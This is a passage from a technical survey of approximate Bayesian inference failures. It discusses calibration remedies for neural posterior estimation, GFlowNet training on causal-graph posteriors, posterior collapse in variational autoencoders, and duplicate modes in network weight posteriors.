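Averaging over datasets also makes a finite sample more likely to miss a hypothesis entirely. Suppose a hypothesis has 2% of the posterior weight for a kind of dataset that makes up 1% of simulations. A training set of 1,024 simulated pairs would contain an average of 0.2 pairs with both that hypothesis and that kind of dataset, and about four times out of five it would contain none. Even a training set of 131,072 pairs would contain only about 26.

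Expected coverage is also an average over datasets, so it can be correct even when a network is overconfident for some datasets and conservative for others. Hermans and colleagues stress that the measure guarantees nothing about any single posterior. Expected coverage also cannot detect a network that ignores the data and always outputs the prior, since the prior has perfect expected coverage.

### Remedies

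Averaging the posteriors of several networks was the most reliable remedy in the study. The averaged posterior of five networks trained separately on the same simulations had consistently higher coverage than a single network had on average, though it could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different resampling of the simulations helped less reliably, possibly because each network then had fewer distinct examples.

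An average of five networks can also preserve a hypothesis that four of them drop. If the fifth gives it 2% probability, the average gives it 0.4%. But if no simulated pair represents the hypothesis, all five may well drop it.

Hermans and colleagues also suggest recalibrating a trained network. If its 95% regions cover the truth only 88% of the time, one can instead report regions at a higher nominal level, chosen to give 95% coverage on simulated data. This takes little compute for amortized methods, which need no retraining. But it enlarges regions where $q$ is already high, so it cannot give the right weight to a distant peak that is missing from $q$.

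Later methods change the training. Balanced NPE and coverage-regularized NPE add loss terms that encourage conservative posteriors, while other researchers put a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which includes the Hermans study as a chapter, considers a perfect posterior unattainable and avoiding overconfidence a more realistic aim.

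Laplante and colleagues minimize the worst average loss over all distributions of pairs within a certain distance of the simulated ones. They approximate this with a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\varepsilon\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla\ell_i\|^2\right)^{1/2},\qquad \ell_i=-\log q(\theta_i\mid x_i).$$

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes when $\theta_i$ or $x_i$ moves slightly, so the penalty discourages densities that vary sharply at the training pairs. The penalty omits a second-order term, which would matter for a narrow peak centred on a pair, because the slope in $\theta$ is zero there.

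Across four benchmarks and five simulation budgets, this method was conservative or close to correct in every case except the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations, where it was slightly overconfident. Standard NPE was overconfident on two of the four benchmarks, and larger budgets did not fully correct this. The comparison did not include early stopping, a common way to limit overfitting, though the researchers tested it separately.

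They also inferred two cosmological parameters from simulated universes, using only 900 training simulations. Standard NPE was severely overconfident, balanced NPE was still strongly overconfident, and coverage-regularized NPE was less overconfident, but still so at every level. The new method came closest to correct coverage and gave the true parameters the highest average log density, although the test set had only 100 simulations.

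The theory guarantees an upper bound on the true average loss if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, but the value that can be computed to ensure this is far too conservative in practice. Laplante and colleagues therefore choose $\varepsilon$ by checking calibration on held-out simulations. For the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations, this search raised the total training time from 93 to 1,521 seconds.

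## GFlowNets on a posterior over causal graphs

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the exact posterior. Like minimizing reverse KL, training requires only evaluating this score for the observed data, with no simulated data. But a GFlowNet can be trained on samples drawn in almost any way, and the choice of samples largely determines which errors remain.

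### Building a graph edge by edge

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no cycles. Suppose a researcher has data on exercise, sleep and mood, and wants a posterior over the 25 possible graphs. The GFlowNet starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step it either adds an arrow that creates no cycle or stops. At the first step, it can add any of six arrows or stop. A neural network, the forward policy, gives each option a probability. The series of choices is a trajectory $\tau$, and its probability $P_F(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

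The GFlowNet can build the graph exercise → sleep → mood by adding its two arrows in either order, so $q(G)$, the probability of ending with this graph, is the sum of two trajectory probabilities. An untrained policy that treats all options equally gives each order a probability of $\frac17\times\frac15\times\frac12=\frac1{70}$, so $q(G)=\frac1{35}$. Deleu (2024) notes in *Generative Flow Networks* that a graph with $K$ arrows can be built in $K!$ orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten arrows.

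The backward policy $P_B$ allows training without computing that sum. Given a finished graph, it assigns a probability to each arrow that could have been added last. In the causal-graph experiments below, all arrows are equally likely, so every order has $P_B(\tau\mid G)=1/K!$. Other applications learn the backward policy as well.

Let $R(G)$ be the prior probability of graph $G$ times the likelihood of the data. The trajectory balance loss for a trajectory that ends in $G$ is

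$$L(\tau)=\delta(\tau)^2,\qquad \delta(\tau)=\log\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(G)\,P_B(\tau\mid G)},$$

where $Z$ is a single number that training adjusts along with the policy. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then $Z\,P_F(\tau)=R(G)\,P_B(\tau\mid G)$ throughout. Adding this up over all the orders that lead to $G$ gives $Z\,q(G)=R(G)$, because the backward probabilities sum to one. Adding up over all graphs then gives $Z=\sum_G R(G)$, which is the evidence $p(x)$. So $q(G)$ is exactly the posterior probability of $G$.

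The sign of $\delta$ shows the direction of an error. A negative value means that the forward policy gives the trajectory too little probability for the current $Z$. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) call this under-allocation in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*.

### On-policy training follows reverse KL

Training is on-policy if the trajectories come from the current forward policy. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) proves that, for on-policy training, the expected gradient of the trajectory balance loss with respect to the forward policy's parameters is twice the gradient of a reverse KL divergence.

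Let $\omega$ be the parameters of the forward policy. Only $\log P_F$ depends on them, so for a sampled trajectory

$$\nabla_\omega L(\tau)=2\,\delta(\tau)\,\nabla_\omega\log P_F(\tau).$$

The target distribution over trajectories is $P_*(\tau)=R(G)\,P_B(\tau\mid G)/p(x)$. By the product rule, the gradient of the reverse KL is

$$\nabla_\omega\mathrm{KL}(P_F\,\|\,P_*)=\sum_\tau \nabla_\omega P_F(\tau)\,\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_*(\tau)}+\sum_\tau P_F(\tau)\,\nabla_\omega\log P_F(\tau).$$

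The second sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it vanishes. In the first sum, $\nabla_\omega P_F=P_F\nabla_\omega\log P_F$, which turns it into an average over the forward policy. The logarithm there differs from $\delta(\tau)$ only by the constant $\log p(x)-\log Z$. A constant makes no difference, because the average of $\nabla_\omega\log P_F$ is zero. Therefore

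$$\mathbb{E}_{P_F}\big[\nabla_\omega L(\tau)\big]=2\,\nabla_\omega\mathrm{KL}(P_F\,\|\,P_*).$$

With a fixed backward policy, on-policy trajectory balance is thus reverse KL with a different way of reducing gradient noise. The learned $\log Z$ acts as a running average that the update subtracts from the log-ratio, which is a standard way to reduce noise in reverse-KL gradients. The divergence is between distributions over trajectories, and Whitammer and colleagues point out that it is an upper bound on the divergence between the two distributions over finished graphs.

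The derivation treats the sampled trajectories as fixed when differentiating the loss, as standard GFlowNet training does. Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that the full gradient of the average loss has another term, which would lower the average by steering the sampler away from trajectories with large errors, leaving those errors uncorrected.

### A missing graph

Two variables, sleep and mood, have three possible causal graphs: no arrow, sleep → mood and mood → sleep. If the effects are linear with Gaussian noise, the usual priors give the two arrows the same likelihood, however much observational data there is. But more sleep can improve mood only if the arrow runs from sleep to mood. Suppose the posterior is 0.02 for no arrow and 0.49 for each direction.

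Suppose $q$ gives mood → sleep a probability of one in a million and divides the rest correctly between the other two graphs. $Z$ can settle at 51% of its true value, which makes the loss zero on those two. On mood → sleep, $\delta$ is −13.8 and the loss is 190, but on-policy training samples that graph only once in a million trajectories, so it adds just 0.00019 to the average loss. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, warn that the measured loss can look converged while the balance condition fails badly on modes that training has not discovered.

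Off-policy training draws trajectories from a distribution other than the current policy's. If a tenth of them come from a policy that picks each of the three options with equal probability, the missing graph makes up 3.3% of the samples and adds 6.3 to the average loss. The average gradient that raises its probability is then about 33,000 times as large as before.

Trajectory balance needs no correction when the sampler changes. Its loss is zero on all trajectories only at the exact posterior, so any sampler that gives every trajectory nonzero probability leads to the same optimum. Off-policy reverse KL needs importance weights like those in reweighted wake-sleep, which divide each sample's probability under the forward policy by its probability under the sampler. For the missing graph this weight is 0.00003, which exactly cancels the extra sampling. On average, exploration therefore doesn't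 help reverse KL recover the missing graph, and the uneven weights make the gradient noisier.

### Posteriors over three to five variables

Whitammer and colleagues tested these differences on posteriors small enough to compute exactly. In each of 20 runs, they generated a random causal graph with about as many arrows as variables, drew 100 observations from it with linear effects and Gaussian noise, and discarded the graph. They chose this sample size so that the posterior would have many modes. The prior over graphs was uniform, and the likelihood, averaged over the unknown strengths of the effects, has an exact formula.

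The off-policy runs followed Deleu's approach. The sampler starts by choosing arrows at random and gradually relies more on the forward policy, but it always makes some random choices. A replay buffer stores the results and supplies each training batch.

To find $q(G)$ for every graph, the researchers started with probability 1 on the empty graph and used the forward policy to propagate it through every possible arrow addition. They compared the result with the true posterior using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to the midpoint between them, so swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change it. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions with no overlap.

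| Training objective | 3 variables (25 graphs) | 4 variables (543 graphs) | 5 variables (29,281 graphs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Modified detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

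(Modified detailed balance is a related loss that compares two graphs differing by one arrow, instead of whole trajectories.)

$q$ would produce each of these divergences if it dropped a certain share of the posterior and fit the rest perfectly. For five variables, that share is about 60% for on-policy trajectory balance, 65% for on-policy reverse KL and 99% for off-policy reverse KL, but 0.16% for off-policy trajectory balance. The actual errors need not have this form, but even the best result is compatible with the complete loss of a hypothesis that has 0.1% of the posterior.

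The two on-policy methods differed by less than their standard errors, as expected from the gradient identity. Off-policy trajectory balance came close to the exact posterior, so the model could represent that posterior. The large on-policy errors must therefore come from training rather than from a limited variational family, as with a mean-field $q$.

Off-policy training may have succeeded partly because the problem is small. About 115 batches of 256 graphs could hold every graph over five variables, so random exploration can reach all of them. The error of off-policy trajectory balance also grew roughly in proportion to the number of graphs, rising by factors of 25 and 58 as the graph count rose by factors of 22 and 54. Two increases are too few to establish a trend, but if it continued, the divergence for six variables, with 3.8 million graphs, would be about 0.07.

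### A grid with four modes

In another experiment, Whitammer and colleagues used a 128 by 128 grid with a mode near each corner. The GFlowNet starts at one corner, increases one coordinate at a time and can stop anywhere. The score is 2.501 at the modes and 0.001 between them. Reaching the mode in the opposite corner takes at least 204 moves. A policy that chose uniformly among its three options would have a probability of about $10^{-36}$ of making that many moves without stopping.

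Forward KL found all four modes sooner than the other objectives, but it fitted them imprecisely, showing variation where the target is flat. Reverse KL could reach a low loss without finding every mode. Trajectory balance found all four, fitted them more precisely and reached the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence. Trajectory balance converged much faster with off-policy sampling, which here meant lowering the probability of stopping early in training.

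The advantage of trajectory balance over reverse KL on this grid is consistent with the gradient identity, because this experiment learned the backward policy and the identity doesn't cover updates to that policy. The advantage also depended on task difficulty. On two easier grids, where the score between the modes was a hundred times higher, on-policy trajectory balance and reverse KL did equally well, and both beat forward KL. In a small test with a continuous target, eight Gaussian peaks arranged in a circle, finding the modes again required off-policy exploration.

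### Molecules

The third task was to assemble molecules from a library of building blocks. Each molecule's score was based on a neural network's prediction of how strongly it would bind to a particular protein. There are too many molecules to compute the exact target, so Whitammer and colleagues measured the correlation between $\log q$ and the log of the score on a held-out set of molecules. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1.

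Off-policy trajectory balance gave the best fit and varied least between runs. The on-policy versions of trajectory balance and reverse KL performed similarly, though reverse KL was more sensitive to the learning rate. Off-policy reverse KL did worse than on-policy reverse KL, which the researchers attribute to noise from importance weights. No setting of off-policy forward KL gave an average correlation above 0.1. That result is weak evidence about forward KL as an objective, because the method had no samples from the target and so also had to rely on importance weights.

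A high correlation is weaker evidence than a low Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $q$ were proportional to the square root of the score, it would be far too spread out, yet the correlation would still be 1. The correlation also covers only the held-out molecules, so it can miss the loss of a whole class of molecules absent from that set.

### Training only on samples from the target

Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues (2022) independently derived the same gradient identity in *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks*. They also varied the source of the trajectories. They generated a fraction $\alpha$ by running the backward policy from finished objects drawn from the target, and the rest by running the forward policy. For comparison, they trained the same model on a mixture of forward KL, with weight $\alpha$, and reverse KL.

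For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the two approaches performed similarly, though trajectory balance did slightly better. With target samples alone, trajectory balance did much worse. On a density shaped like two spirals, its average negative log-likelihood on test data was 21.23 nats, compared with 20.17 for forward KL. On eight Gaussian peaks, the gap was only 0.07 nats.

The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the form of the loss may explain it. Suppose $q$ puts weight $e$ on spurious objects, which the target never produces, and scales the target's probabilities by $1-e$. If $Z$ rises to $1/(1-e)$ times its true value, the loss is zero on every sample from the target. Forward KL has no adjustable $Z$ to offset this scaling, so it would still be $-\log(1-e)$. An excess of 1.06 nats would mean that 65% of $q$'s weight is on spurious objects.

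Trajectory balance can leave either kind of error uncorrected. If all the samples come from $q$, a dropped hypothesis hardly changes the average loss. The same is true of a spurious hypothesis if all the samples come from $p$. With a mixture of the two, either error raises the loss noticeably, but when samples from $p$ are unavailable, exploration has to replace them.

### Reaching a mode before learning it

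Mixing uniform random choices into exploration gives every graph some chance of appearing, which is enough for the theory but does not make the search efficient. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) makes this point and therefore proposes a learned exploration policy.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) gives a simple example of the difficulty. A sampler moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. The first and last states have a score of 101 and the others have a score of 1, so each end should get about a third of the probability. A policy with a one-half chance of stopping at each state would reach the far end with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. On-policy training did eventually reach it, after about 190,000 trajectories, probably because learning to visit each low-scoring state makes the next one easier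 to reach. Training had not converged after 200,000 trajectories. Neither adding random steps nor flattening the policy's probabilities was enough to solve the problem.

Their own method trains a second GFlowNet to generate trajectories on which the first has a high loss. This directs samples to known errors more efficiently, but the second GFlowNet can't direct samples to a region until it, too, has found that region or generalized to it. Larger batches help little because, as Younis and colleagues note, a policy that reaches a mode with probability $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/\varepsilon$ samples to find it, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way. They trained 64 GFlowNets, with a fixed total number of samples, on a design task that resembles plant breeding and has 1,024 optimal genomes. When the GFlowNets shared gradients, and so acted as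 one policy, they found 20% of the optima. Independent GFlowNets found 31%, and a version that divided the space between them found 39%.

Neural networks can partly make up for limited exploration by generalizing. If a network learns from the graphs it has visited that exercise probably affects sleep, it may assign suitable probabilities to graphs it has never visited. With 20 variables, the larger size in Deleu's simulations, there are about $10^{72}$ graphs, so the network has to rely mostly on generalization.

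Checking the result is also much harder at that size. According to Deleu, calculating $q$ exactly becomes impractical from seven variables onward. For a larger graph, one can estimate $q(G)$ by sampling some of the orders in which the GFlowNet could have added its arrows. But a graph with 40 arrows has about $8\times10^{47}$ orders with widely varying probabilities, so the estimate is noisy. This method also requires someone to choose the graph first, and $q$ may have dropped a graph that nobody has thought to check.

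More data can make training harder too. Deleu warns that with a large dataset the posterior becomes sharply peaked, and a single arrow can change $\log R(G)$ enormously, a jump the network has to reproduce. Dividing the log-score by a constant $\alpha$ would shrink these jumps, but the GFlowNet would then learn a flattened distribution proportional to $p^{1/\alpha}$. The results with 100 observations may therefore not carry over to much larger datasets.

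### Tests on language models

Researchers have also used trajectory balance to train language models, where each step adds a piece of text. *FlowRL* (2025) applies it to mathematical reasoning, using a gradient equivalence to turn a KL objective into trajectory balance. It measures the accuracy of the model's answers, which can improve even if the model has lost many valid ways of reaching them. *GFlowRL* (2026) removes the learned $\log Z$, reporting that in large models it behaves mostly as noise for much of training.

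*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison with a known posterior. The target is the distribution of a small language model's responses to a prompt, given that the response shows some unwanted behaviour, such as swearing. The researchers generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts and kept those that matched a text pattern for the behaviour, which gave them exact samples from the posterior. The 21 tasks cover behaviours with frequencies from one in ten responses to one in 100,000.

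The simplest method compared was ordinary fine-tuning on true posterior samples, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. Collecting these samples takes many responses, because a behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000 appears about once in that many. GFlowNet training and several other methods try to reduce this number by learning from the output of the model being trained, which should show the behaviour increasingly often. None was more efficient than ordinary fine-tuning. At larger budgets, they had higher KL in both directions, except that the GFlowNet's reverse KL was slightly lower at its largest budget, by less than one standard error.

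High divergences usually came from failed runs on the rarest behaviours, where the methods found few examples to learn from. The test is harder in one respect than many earlier ones, because Xun and colleagues gave each method only a yes-or-no label, with no score for coming close. A posterior over causal graphs is easier in this respect, since adding one correct arrow usually improves the score, which helps the method find better graphs. Where the score doesn't improve step by step like this, a GFlowNet has to find each mode by chance.

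## Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders

In most cases so far, the model was fixed and training changed only $q$. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns the model and $q$ together, so the target posterior changes during training. This makes a different failure possible, in which $q$ matches its target exactly but contains no information about the data.

### Reconstruction minus KL

A VAE assumes that each observation $x$, such as an image, comes from a few unobserved numbers $z$, called latent variables or latents. Their prior $p(z)$ is usually a standard Gaussian. One network, the decoder, turns $z$ into a distribution over observations, $p(x\mid z)$. An inference network, here called the encoder, outputs $q(z\mid x)$. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the ELBO, averaged over the data:

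$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

This is the ELBO from the first section, where the expected log-likelihood now measures how well the decoder reconstructs $x$ from a $z$ drawn from $q$.

Posterior collapse means that for some or all latents, $q$ equals the prior for every observation $x$. It is nearly the opposite of mode collapse, where $q$ is too narrow and misses some hypotheses. A collapsed $q$ is wide enough to cover everything the prior covers, but the latent carries no information about $x$.

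*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two states that can occur separately during training: inference collapse, in which $q(z\mid x)$ equals the prior, and model collapse, in which the exact posterior $p(z\mid x)$ equals the prior. The approximation is wrong if only $q$ has collapsed, but if both have collapsed, $q$ is correct and the problem lies in the model.

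### A collapse that is exactly right

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a VAE simple enough to solve. The encoder and decoder are both linear, and the decoder models the data as $x=Wz+\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This model is probabilistic PCA, a statistical version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

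Suppose the data have variances 4, 1.5 and 0.6 along three perpendicular directions, and the noise variance is fixed at 1. At the optimum, each latent has its own direction. If the decoder multiplies a latent by $w$, the model's variance along that direction is $w^2+1$. The likelihood is highest when this equals the data variance $\lambda$, so $w^2=\lambda-1$. In the third direction, $\lambda-1$ is negative because the noise variance exceeds the data variance, so the best possible value is $w=0$.

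The exact posterior variance of a latent is $1/(1+w^2)$:

| Data variance | $w^2$ | Posterior variance | Average KL to the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third latent has collapsed, but the approximation did not cause this. The exact posterior here is Gaussian with no correlations, so $q$ equals it and the reverse KL is zero. Maximizing the exact likelihood would give the same solution.

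Lucas and colleagues also prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. Rotating the latents leaves the likelihood unchanged but changes their correlations in the exact posterior. An independent $q$ cannot match these correlations, so at any point where they exist, a small rotation that reduces them raises the ELBO, and the point cannot be a local maximum.

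The result depends on the noise variance. At 0.5, all three latents would be active, with posterior variances of 0.125, 0.33 and 0.83. If training also learns the noise variance, any value up to 0.6 fits these data equally well. At 0.6, the noise accounts for all the variance in the third direction, so the third latent can stay collapsed without lowering the likelihood.

### Noise variance in deep networks

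To see whether this carries over, Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on images of handwritten digits. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL to the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. After training, they readjusted the noise variance to suit each finished network and measured the ELBO again:

| Noise variance during training | Latents collapsed | ELBO after readjustment |
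|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | −1,098 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27% | −1,018 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3% | −1,191 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0% | −2,091 |
| Learned, starting at 10 | 74% | −1,022 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 48% | −1,011 |
| Learned, starting at 0.001 | 27% | −1,039 |

With fixed noise, collapse rises with the noise variance, as the linear model predicts. However, the best fit in the table comes from a network with almost half of its latents collapsed, so some collapse may mean that the network has more latents than it needs. The linear model doesn't predict the differences among the last three rows. Those networks all learned a noise variance of about 1.2 or 1.3, but the variance they started from affected how many latents they used, which suggests that deep VAEs have local optima that the linear one lacks.

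*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold to nonlinear networks. It predicts that every latent collapses once the noise variance exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction, which would be 4 in the example. In a test on eight-dimensional Gaussian data with a largest variance of 1, the KL of a nonlinear VAE fell to zero at the predicted threshold.

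Their argument is about whether the collapsed solution is stable, but it can be stable without being the best one. Suppose 99% of observations are at 0 and 1% are at 10. The variance is 0.99, so the criterion predicts collapse at a noise variance of 2. But a decoder that maps the top 1% of the prior to 10 and the rest to 0 would raise the average log-likelihood by 0.19 nats. A small change to the collapsed decoder would not reveal this gain, so training could miss the rare cluster.

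### Decoders that can do without the latent

Researchers first described the problem in detail in models of text. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a VAE whose decoder predicts each word from $z$ and the previous words. They hoped $z$ would represent global features such as topic and style. In nearly all straightforward training runs, $q$ became equal to the prior.

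They argue that such a decoder can model sentences almost optimally without $z$. Maximizing the ELBO then tends to leave $z$ unused, because of the same bias towards easily approximated models that Turner and Sahani found in time series. If a decoder doesn't use $z$, the exact posterior is the prior, which $q$ can match perfectly. If it does use $z$, the posterior may have a shape that $q$ cannot match, in which case the ELBO is lower for the same likelihood.

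The remedy this explanation suggests is a weaker decoder. Bowman and colleagues used word dropout, which hides some of the previous words from the decoder during training. They combined it with KL annealing, which multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts at zero and gradually rises to one. (Temperature annealing, a method for finding missing modes, changes the target instead.)

On a standard collection of news text, an ordinary language model had a loss of 100 nats per sentence. The VAE's loss was 101, of which the KL was only 2. Without both techniques, the KL was reliably zero. When the decoder saw no previous words, the KL rose to 15 and the VAE's loss was 125, compared with 135 for an equally restricted language model. Weakening the decoder made the latent useful, but it also made the VAE a much worse model of the text.

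A strong decoder isn't necessary for collapse, however, since it also happens with the linear decoder of Lucas and colleagues.

### An encoder that lags behind

He et al. studied how training reaches the collapsed state by training a VAE with a single latent variable on artificial sequences and tracking the means of both $q$ and the exact posterior. Both started near the prior. As the decoder began to use $z$, the exact posterior moved away from the prior for some observations, but $q$ stayed near it. Eventually the exact posterior returned to the prior.

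The linear example shows why a slow encoder could have this effect. If $q$ is held at the prior in the direction with variance 4, the decoder receives a $z$ unrelated to $x$, and using it with $w^2=3$ adds error to the reconstruction. The ELBO is then 1.5 nats lower than with $w=0$, although with the exact posterior it would be 0.81 nats higher. Until the encoder improves, the decoder's updates push $w$ towards zero. A linear VAE can still escape because the collapsed point is not a local maximum for this direction, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

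The remedy is to train the encoder almost to convergence before each decoder update, which usually took 30 to 100 steps. He and colleagues returned to normal training once $z$ stopped gaining information about $x$, generally within five passes through the data. Their results on questions and answers from Yahoo were:

| Method | Loss per text (nats) | KL to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without latents | 328.0 | – |
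| Standard VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 |
| Extra encoder training | 328.2 | 5.6 |
| Extra encoder training and KL annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 |

Extra encoder training prevented collapse without changing the objective, which is good evidence that lag contributes to collapse. On this dataset, the method beat the language model only when combined with annealing, but on Yelp reviews it did so alone. Training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as for a standard VAE. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) describes this as too slow and proposes batch normalization in the encoder, which adds almost no training time.

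The KL alone can be a misleading measure of how much a latent is used. It is the sum of the mutual information between $x$ and $z$ and the KL from the average of $q$ over all observations to the prior. When He and colleagues trained with annealing on the Yelp reviews, the KL rose early but the mutual information stayed small, because the encoder had moved $q$ away from the prior in much the same way for every text.

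### Non-identifiability

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) gives an exact condition for posterior collapse. A latent variable is non-identifiable if the likelihood of the observed data is the same for all its values. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable.

One of their examples is a VAE with two clusters and a very flexible decoder, fitted to data that also have two clusters. One optimum assigns a cluster to each group. Another makes both clusters identical, each reproducing the whole dataset. Both optima have the same likelihood, but at the second, knowing an observation's cluster reveals nothing about the observation. In another experiment, they used MCMC instead of variational inference on probabilistic PCA, and the posterior still approached the prior as the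 noise grew.

This condition is compatible with the other explanations. It identifies the decoders for which the exact posterior collapses, while a strong decoder and a lagging encoder help explain why training ends at such a decoder. The theorem doesn't cover inference collapse, where $q$ equals the prior but the exact posterior does not.

The corresponding remedy is a decoder that must give different outputs for different values of $z$. Wang and colleagues build one from gradients of convex functions. On images of clothing, the share of latents whose posterior mean varied noticeably between observations rose from 10% to 100%, and the average log-likelihood on test data improved from −258.8 to −242.3. On the Yahoo text, the share rose from 0% to 80%, with almost no change in fit (−519.7 to −519.5). The main drawback is the extra computation, since training requires gradients of gradients.

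The constraint rules out exact collapse but allows a latent to have a negligible effect. In the linear example, a decoder with $w=0.01$ for the third latent satisfies the constraint, and the posterior variance is 0.9999. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, object to the restriction on the architecture and replace it with an extra loss term, which they tested on five image datasets.

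### When KL annealing can help

In the linear model, the weight $\beta$ on the KL term has the same effect on collapse as the noise variance. With the noise variance fixed at 1, a latent collapses if the data variance along its direction is below $\beta$. Hirn (2026) describes this as automatic pruning, in which raising $\beta$ removes latents in order from least to most useful.

With KL annealing, the third latent in the example would therefore become active early in training and collapse once the KL weight $\beta$ passed 0.6. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, prove a general version of this result for data with one signal direction. If the signal has strength $\rho$ and the background noise has variance $\eta$, the latent collapses whenever $\beta>\rho+\eta$, however long training continues. Annealing $\beta$ up to 1 leads to the same final state as keeping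 it at 1 throughout, though a well-chosen schedule speeds up convergence and a very slow one delays it.

More data do not remove the threshold either. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023), by the same researchers, uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics to derive a value of $\beta$ above which collapse is inevitable for any dataset size. They saw the same pattern in nonlinear VAEs on real data. A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but in a VAE each new observation adds its own latent variable and KL penalty.

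Deep networks can have several optima, so annealing may change which one training reaches. That would explain why He and colleagues got better results when they combined annealing with extra encoder training. On its own, annealing has worked poorly. Lucas and colleagues found that latents typically collapsed again once the weight returned to one, and *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) reports that annealing normally needs word dropout or early stopping to work.

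### Collapse from a bad starting point

Recent work has not settled on a single cause. *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes a new explanation for collapse in VAEs and a remedy based on equalizing variances. Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization*, also find the problem in deep Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of each layer of random functions into the next.

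With a prior mean of zero and the usual starting values, training often made $q$ equal to the prior, and the model treated all the data as noise. The researchers compare this to the local optima described by Lucas and colleagues. Most users avoid this collapse by giving the inner layers a linear prior mean, so that each layer initially passes its input on almost unchanged. They usually justify this by saying that very deep models otherwise lose information between layers, but people use the linear mean even with two layers, where this is hardly a concern.

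Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues argue that the linear mean works because it provides a better starting point. To test this, they kept the zero prior mean and chose starting values for $q$ that imitate the linear one. On artificial data and eight standard regression datasets, these values prevented collapse where the usual ones had not, and the models predicted about as well as those with the linear mean, sometimes better. The models with the usual starting values had therefore collapsed even though a better fit was available, unlike the third latent in the linear example. Models that use the linear mean can still collapse if the inner layers start with too much variance.

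## Duplicate modes and distinct hypotheses in neural network posteriors

The weights of a neural network have a milder form of non-identifiability. For almost any setting of the weights, a huge number of other settings compute exactly the same function. The posterior over the weights therefore has many identical peaks, and an approximation can miss some of them without affecting its predictions. But the posterior can also have peaks that correspond to different functions, and missing one of those changes the predictions. A KL divergence between distributions over the weights doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

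### Label switching

Mixture models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the data come from two equally large clusters, centred at 1 and 4. A model with cluster A at 1 and cluster B at 4 describes the same distribution as one with A at 4 and B at 1, so if the prior treats A and B alike, each version gets half of the posterior probability. Statisticians call this label switching. With $K$ clusters there are $K!$ versions.

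The two peaks in the Old Faithful posterior were copies of this kind, so the mean-field fit's collapse onto one of them did not in itself affect predictions. Averaging the parameters over both copies would have changed the predictions. In the example with centres at 1 and 4, A and B both have a posterior mean of 2.5, and a model with both centres at 2.5 describes neither cluster. The Gaussian that minimizes forward KL has its mean at this point.

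### Permutations and signs

The hidden units of a network are interchangeable in the same way. Take a network with one input and ten hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{10}a_j\tanh(b_jx+c_j).$$

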